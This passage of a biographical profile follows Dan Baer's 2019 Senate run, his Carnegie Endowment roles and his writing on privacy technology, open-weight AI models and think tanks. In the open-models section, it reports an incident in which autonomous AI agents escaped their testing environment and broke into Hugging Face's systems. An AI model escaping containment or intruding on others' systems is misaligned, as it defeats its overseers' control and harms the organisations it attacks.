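Baer named climate change and Trump as the biggest issues, according to the Post Independent's *Senate candidate challenging Gardner sees climate change, Trump as biggest issues*. He wanted to achieve universal health coverage by building on the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law. He told The Advocate that this meant "Medicare for those who need it", opening the public insurance programme to people with little or no insurance. He also campaigned for gun reform and better education. Gardner sat on the Foreign Relations Committee, so Baer could present his diplomatic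 experience as a reason to choose him over the other Democrats. The Denver television station 9News compared him to the less ideological candidates with foreign policy or military experience whom Democrats had run in 2018, such as Jason Crow, who took a House seat from a Republican.

Fundraising was again his strength. The Gazette's *Democrats running for Gardner's U.S. Senate seat rake in $4.5M* (2019) gives the figures for his first quarter as a candidate.

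| Candidate | Raised, April–June 2019 | In the bank on June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnston, former state senator | $1,593,890 | $2,634,131 |
| Dan Baer | $1,101,812 | $1,008,342 |
| John Walsh, former US attorney | $776,428 | $582,261 |
| Andrew Romanoff, former speaker of the Colorado House | $502,890 | $730,281 |
| Cory Gardner (Republican) | $2,009,253 | $4,919,791 |

Baer also transferred $243,726 left over from 2017, which brought his total receipts to about $1.35 million. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that he spent about $335,000 of it in the quarter. His campaign said that no openly LGBTQ candidate for Congress had raised as much in a quarter. But Romanoff, who had raised less than half as much as Baer, led a recent poll of the primary.

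Hickenlooper, who had been running for president, joined the Senate race on August 22 and immediately became the front-runner (Riccardi, 2019). The three Democrats who had raised the most money withdrew within three weeks, first Johnston, then Walsh, and then Baer on September 12. Baer explained that Hickenlooper's entry "changes the odds" (The Colorado Sun, 2019).

Hickenlooper's entry does not fully explain why Baer's fundraising slowed. Baer raised only about $272,000 in the third quarter, according to The Colorado Sun (2019). At his earlier pace, he would have raised at least twice that in the more than seven weeks of the quarter before Hickenlooper announced. Either the enthusiasm of the launch had worn off or donors were already waiting to see what Hickenlooper would do.

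On the day he withdrew, Baer endorsed Hickenlooper, his former boss, in a video quoted in Denver7's *Colorado's Democratic Senate field continues to clear as Dan Baer drops out*, calling him "the candidate who will beat Cory Gardner next November". The endorsement fit poorly with his campaign's calls for "new voices" and "new leaders". Some candidates who stayed in resented the party's preference for Hickenlooper, and six women in the race had asked the Democrats' Senate campaign committee to take back its early endorsement of him. Baer replied that the party had to win the seat, and Hickenlooper beat Gardner in 2020. Westword wrote that Baer was entitled to feel "snake-bitten" after going through the same thing twice.

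### Senior posts at the Carnegie Endowment

Baer next joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its biographies of him give no starting date, but they list no other post after his Denver fellowship ended in 2019. An undated biography from Foreign Policy for America, an advocacy group, lists him as a senior fellow, which was probably an earlier title. By January 2026, according to Carnegie, he was senior vice president for policy research and director of the Europe Program.

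The biography does not describe what the first of those posts covers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Senior Leadership* page from August 2026 lists five vice presidents for studies, who divide oversight of its research under the president. Andrew Weiss, for example, oversees work on Russia, Ukraine and Eurasia, and Corey Hinderstein oversees the programmes on technology, nuclear policy and climate. The Endowment's Brussels centre, Carnegie Europe, has its own director, Rosa Balfour, so directing the Europe Program did not put Baer in charge of all the Endowment's work on Europe. He was also affiliated with the climate programme.

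By June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had shortened Baer's title to senior vice president and director of the Europe Program. The biography mentions no change in his duties, so only the wording may have changed.

Baer had also written a book for general readers, *The Four Tests: What It Will Take to Keep America Strong and Good*. Its publisher, Simon & Schuster, describes it as an optimistic roadmap to the tests the United States must meet to keep its leadership and power in this century. The title treats strength and goodness as compatible aims, as Baer had in his 2013 Senate testimony. The publisher quotes *Kirkus Reviews* as calling the book "lucidly argued", but a phrase chosen to sell the book is poor evidence of how critics judged its argument.

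### Interim president in 2026

On January 15, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, its tenth president, would step down in July after nearly five years and return to Stanford University. Jane Hartley, who chairs the board of trustees, was to lead the search for a successor. On June 11, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) named Avril Haines, director of national intelligence under President Biden, as its eleventh president, starting on September 28.

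Baer filled the gap between Cuéllar's departure in July and Haines's arrival. Neither announcement mentions him or an interim president, but the Carnegie Endowment listed him in that role in August. Based on those dates, he would have held the job for between two and three months.

The institution Baer looked after had changed a good deal under Cuéllar. It had opened a centre in Berlin after Russia's invasion of Ukraine forced its Moscow centre to close. It had also added offices in Singapore and in Palo Alto, California, started a climate programme and built up its expertise on AI. While the presidency was changing hands, Baer addressed AI in *Mission over Model* (Baer, 2026), an essay about the Endowment's own work.

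Baer had little room to set a new direction. The trustees had chosen Haines before Cuéllar left, so the staff knew who would make the long-term decisions and when. A president of the Endowment also has less control over its message than an ambassador has over an embassy's, because the Endowment takes no institutional positions on public policy and its scholars publish under their own names.

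## His writing on technology and AI

Since leaving public office, Baer has put his name to three substantial texts on technology. Two are joint works, so although he endorsed them, it is unclear which ideas were his. He wrote the third, *Mission over Model*, alone while he was the Carnegie Endowment's interim president, and it is the best guide to his own views on AI.

### Analysing data without exposing people

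*Privacy Is Power*, a January 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article by Imbrie, Baer and four colleagues, urged democracies to work together to develop privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing the individuals in it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes the article as an opinion piece by a team of its own authors, with coauthors including Baer.

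One such method is secret sharing. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many of their patients in total reacted badly to a drug, but none may disclose its own figure. Each hospital splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two hospitals. It then adds the three numbers it holds and publishes the sum.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | True figure |
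|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's figure, split | 50 | −41 | 3 | 12 |
| Hospital B's figure, split | 18 | 25 | −36 | 7 |
| Hospital C's figure, split | −30 | 44 | 6 | 20 |
| Published sum | 38 | 28 | −27 | 39 |

The three published sums add up to 39, the correct total, and no hospital has seen another's figure. But two hospitals that share their figures can subtract them from the total and learn the third hospital's. Every participant also has to exchange numbers with every other, which becomes slow and expensive with large datasets. This is one reason Imbrie and colleagues wanted more public money for better algorithms and chips.

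Their political argument began with a disappointment Baer knew from his human rights work. In the 1990s many people had expected the Internet to spread freedom, but by the 2010s authoritarian governments were using it for repression. According to the summary in Democracy Digest's *PETs’ potential*, Baer and his co-authors wanted democracies to start again without assuming that new technology liberates people, or that a country must choose between privacy and using data. Because China has the advantage of scale, they thought the United States and its partners should back technologies that suited their own strengths, in fields such as medical research, energy and the fight against money laundering.

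They wanted governments to pay for basic research, hold competitions and support free, open-source protocols rather than pick the winning techniques. They feared that if every American hospital ran one company's proprietary software, that company could control all the country's cancer data. They also called for legislation, new ways to review the ethics of data sharing, and frank discussion with citizens. Baer had expressed the same preference for cooperation over central control when discussing the Internet in 2011, but this time he also endorsed new laws.

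The geopolitical part of the argument is less convincing. The paper predicted that whoever first adopted these methods to govern the world's data-sharing networks would gain an advantage. But anyone, including China, can copy an open-source protocol, so the advantage would have to come from the networks rather than the technology. These methods also don't stop a government from misusing the results. Police could, for example, use totals that identify no one to decide which district to watch.

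### Open and closed AI models

In late April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment brought experts to Bellagio, Italy, to discuss how to govern foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that drive its behaviour. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the models, while developers of closed models keep them private.

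Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) published the results that July in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*. The paper has eighteen authors, including employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The names after Jon Bateman's are in alphabetical order, so Baer's place near the top of the list is little indication of his share of the work.

The group set out seven points of emerging agreement, centrally that open and closed models both have legitimate uses and will exist side by side, so the practical question is where to draw the line in particular cases. The group knew of no harm that outweighed the apparent benefits for the vast majority of models released by then. They also lacked compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should not have. They called that judgement tentative because it was still unclear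 how to assess a model's overall impact.

The group agreed that publishing the weights tends to magnify a model's potential for both good and harm. Independent researchers can find and fix flaws, but criminals can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are published. For the most capable models, the group therefore recommended "precautionary friction" before any open release, such as releasing the model in stages or giving selected outsiders limited access.

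The group proposed judging a model's release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with other tools, such as a search engine. They wanted developers to weigh marginal benefits in the same way. The result depends heavily on the baseline, and the group left open how to choose it. If the baseline includes every model already on the Internet, each release makes the next one look safer, even as the total danger grows.

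The remaining points of agreement were that openness can extend to a model's code, training data and documentation as well as its weights, that many open models do not meet the strict definition of open-source software, and that a decision to release a model is partly a value judgement, which developers should explain in public.

The paper leaves the harder problems to seventeen open questions. One is whether better tests of models would settle disputes about danger, or whether people would still disagree about where the danger starts. Another is how well companies monitor the use of their closed models. The safety case for closed models depends heavily on this monitoring, but the authors found little public information about how common or effective it was. They also asked how to divide responsibility between companies and governments, and suggested that insurers might act as "soft" regulators.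 They thought it conceivable that the major powers would agree on a narrow set of international rules aimed at the risk of humans losing control of AI.

The points of agreement were not binding, which must have made them easier to sign. Some of the people who cleared the industry's past releases also worked for companies that had made those releases. But the paper moved the argument from whether open models should exist to which ones need more caution, and later events made that question more pressing.

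*Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then narrowed the gap, although Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations. In July 2026, according to *Openness as Antidote*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, autonomous AI agents from OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could not contain the intrusion with closed American models, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight one. The group at Bellagio had warned that the real effects of a release can differ from the theoretical ones, and in this case an open model helped to stop an American lab's agents.

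### How AI may change think tanks

*Mission over Model* is about a smaller subject, the future of research organisations like Carnegie. Baer offers five "emergent intuitions", which he declines to call predictions. He describes his hypotheses as "weakly held and piecemeal" and says he wants to start conversations, not finish them. According to a note at the end, he wrote the article without using AI.

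According to Baer, funders increasingly expect AI to make researchers more productive, so a report that once took six months should now take much less time. But he expects Carnegie to publish less, because the scarcity that created think tanks has ended. Its staff used to drop printed reports at Senate offices, knowing that people there wanted them, but AI can now produce a decent primer on almost any subject.

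Baer pictures Carnegie's past output as a pyramid, with a little original research at the top, a broader layer synthesizing other people's work in the middle, and short explanatory pieces at the base. He expects the two lower layers to shrink considerably, and more effort to go into fieldwork, challenges to conventional wisdom, and frameworks that help readers understand complicated problems.

In Baer's view, AI would change what makes a good scholar. He admits that some people built careers on writing well without being especially original, and compares them to portrait painters before photography, when only a person could make a likeness. If AI can summarise how NATO protects Europe, the scholar has to think about what a different European security order might look like. The core skills become choosing, refining and improving ideas, often with other people. He therefore expects small workshops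 to matter more than lectures, and organisations to use them to develop ideas as well as spread them.

If AI takes over most summaries and explainers, Carnegie could find it harder to develop new experts. Baer argues that writing trains the writer, and that few scholars could imagine being an expert on a subject they had never written about. Summaries and explainers are a natural way for junior researchers to get that training, so Carnegie might have to keep assigning some of them for that purpose. Baer says only that AI will probably change how the organisation recruits and trains staff.

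Baer also thinks that experts may come back into favour. When anyone can generate an authoritative-looking report supporting any position, officials and investors will want someone they trust to tell them what is missing or distorted. A Senate aide reads policy papers but also sees videos on social media and hears from relatives about a striking graph. Experts will therefore have to take their findings to the right audiences through opinion articles, short videos and direct conversation. Baer suspects that the successful ones will be "charismatic intellectuals", whom Carnegie has not usually looked for when hiring.

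He concedes that the worst of these will be charlatans. That is a serious problem for his argument, because people who need help judging research will also struggle to judge the helper. His answer is to rely on the expert's and the institution's reputations for quality and independence. That is reasonable for Carnegie, which has more than a century of reputation to draw on, but it does little to help a good but unknown researcher.

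Baer thinks researchers in his field have worried too much about AI's effect on writing and thought too little about the new research it allows. Most trained as political scientists or theorists and relied on economists and pollsters for numbers. With AI, one researcher could collect every statement that EU foreign ministries made between 1998 and 2024, translate them all into English and search them for any of 200 terms. Another could combine World Bank, climate and corruption data for the fifty largest economies.

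Baer also mentions Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer runs a scenario thousands or millions of times with varying inputs and counts how often each outcome occurs. Policy researchers might use it alongside war games about escalation towards nuclear conflict. The archive of statements is a safer example, because a simulation of nuclear escalation only shows what follows from its assumptions, and there is very little experience to check them against. Baer expects such methods to support "moderate confidence" in some answers and to help researchers drop bad hunches sooner. He warns that researchers would need considerable retraining, from framing the question to checking the facts.

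### Keeping some research private

Baer calls his fifth intuition the most provocative. Carnegie has long made its research public and free by default. Baer wonders whether pressure will grow to keep more of it private, but writes that he is "certainly not recommending" that change.

One argument for keeping research private is that Carnegie loses control of its work when people read it through an AI model. Baer compares the result to a journalist's quotation that keeps the caveat and drops the statement. Authors also get less credit, and Baer thinks a chatbot's answer is far less likely than a signed report to lead to a congressional hearing or a call from a foreign ministry. Donors want evidence that their grants make a difference, which is hard to provide if the research mostly ends up as raw material for models. Private briefings and Carnegie's own datasets would be easier to cite as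 evidence.

Baer also gives reasons to keep publishing freely. AI models already spread some of Carnegie's ideas well beyond its small, elite readership, and he admits to some pride when a model cites a Carnegie article in a briefing note he requested. He says free publication has also been "core to who we are". If Carnegie withheld its best work, it would become something like a private intelligence organisation for the public good, and he expects that choice to be uncomfortable.

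Baer answers that Carnegie should be loyal to "the mission, not the model", where the model is its way of working. On this view, Carnegie may change its practice of publishing freely if other means serve peace better. But he defines the mission as informing policymakers *and the general public*, so withholding much of the work would damage part of the mission itself. Students, journalists and officials of poorer governments would lose access first, and outside scholars could not check research they had never seen. It makes more sense for Carnegie to protect confidential interviews, which it must do anyway, and to share them better among its own staff, as Baer also proposes.

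### Can human experts stay ahead?

The case for private research depends on what Baer calls "a bet on ourselves". Carnegie would have to be confident that its scholars could keep producing better and fresher insights than AI models through research, dialogue and fieldwork, because otherwise nobody would need to come to Carnegie for them. Baer says this may be hubris and that "time will tell".

Baer supports the bet with a childhood memory. His parents bought a thirty-volume encyclopedia in 1986, and it worked well for homework, but by the end of high school it was hard to write a good essay from it alone. He expects AI's primers to fall short in the same way, so people will still need help with nuance and with whatever the primers leave out. But he also expects the models to improve, which a printed encyclopedia can't do.

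He also warns against complacency. Models sometimes invent books, data or events, and he thinks the attention to these hallucinations has partly been "collective self-soothing" about the superiority of human work. He expects the errors to become subtler, which would make them harder for readers to spot. That strengthens the case for having experts check a model's output, but it does not show that the experts have better ideas.

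How fast models catch up depends partly on how easily they can test their ideas. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a system can try many ideas and discard the failures. No program can check whether a plan for European security would work, and it may take decades to find out. Models will therefore probably take longer to match human judgement in Baer's field, but human experts will also find it hard to prove that their ideas are better.

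Access is the safer part of his bet. A Ukrainian soldier or a German arms manufacturer may tell a trusted visitor something they would never put in writing, and a more intelligent model would not learn it by reading more. His hope that scholars freed from routine work will produce the most original thinking is riskier, because models are improving quickly and an institution that reorganised itself around a human lead could lose that lead within a few years.

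### Talks with Chinese experts

Baer says little about AI in international politics, but he draws on his own experience in one remark about track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. In *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (Vincent, 2024), the retired American general Jack Shanahan explains that the unofficial format allows candid discussion between countries that might not manage it in official talks.

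Baer writes that he met Chinese experts at several track 2 events in the two years before August 2026. He noticed that the conversation, which had once felt "bifurcated", increasingly had "some areas of overlap", though the participants still disagreed on fundamental questions. He does not name the events or say what the overlap was.

Such meetings are often off the record. One example is the digital economy dialogue in Beijing in October 2025, which covered AI and semiconductors and produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Nothing links Baer to that meeting, but it shows that American and Chinese experts could agree on joint recommendations. Their governments may not follow them, since people who accept invitations to such talks are likely to be more open to compromise than the officials at home. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the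 survival of the think tank's own AI dialogue with Chinese experts to "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the US and Chinese governments were moving forward with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for reporting incidents. The channel resembles the contact points in the OSCE's cyber measures, a subject Baer knows well, but he does not discuss it in his essay.

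Baer has no other known statements on US–China AI talks, AI risk or AI regulation. His Carnegie Endowment profile lists technology among his areas of expertise but does not mention AI. Some of his colleagues have been much more specific. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, criticized both governments and the AI industry for choosing ceremony over action at that September's summit. Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that Chinese experts were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright. Baer's position at Carnegie is not evidence that he shares their views.
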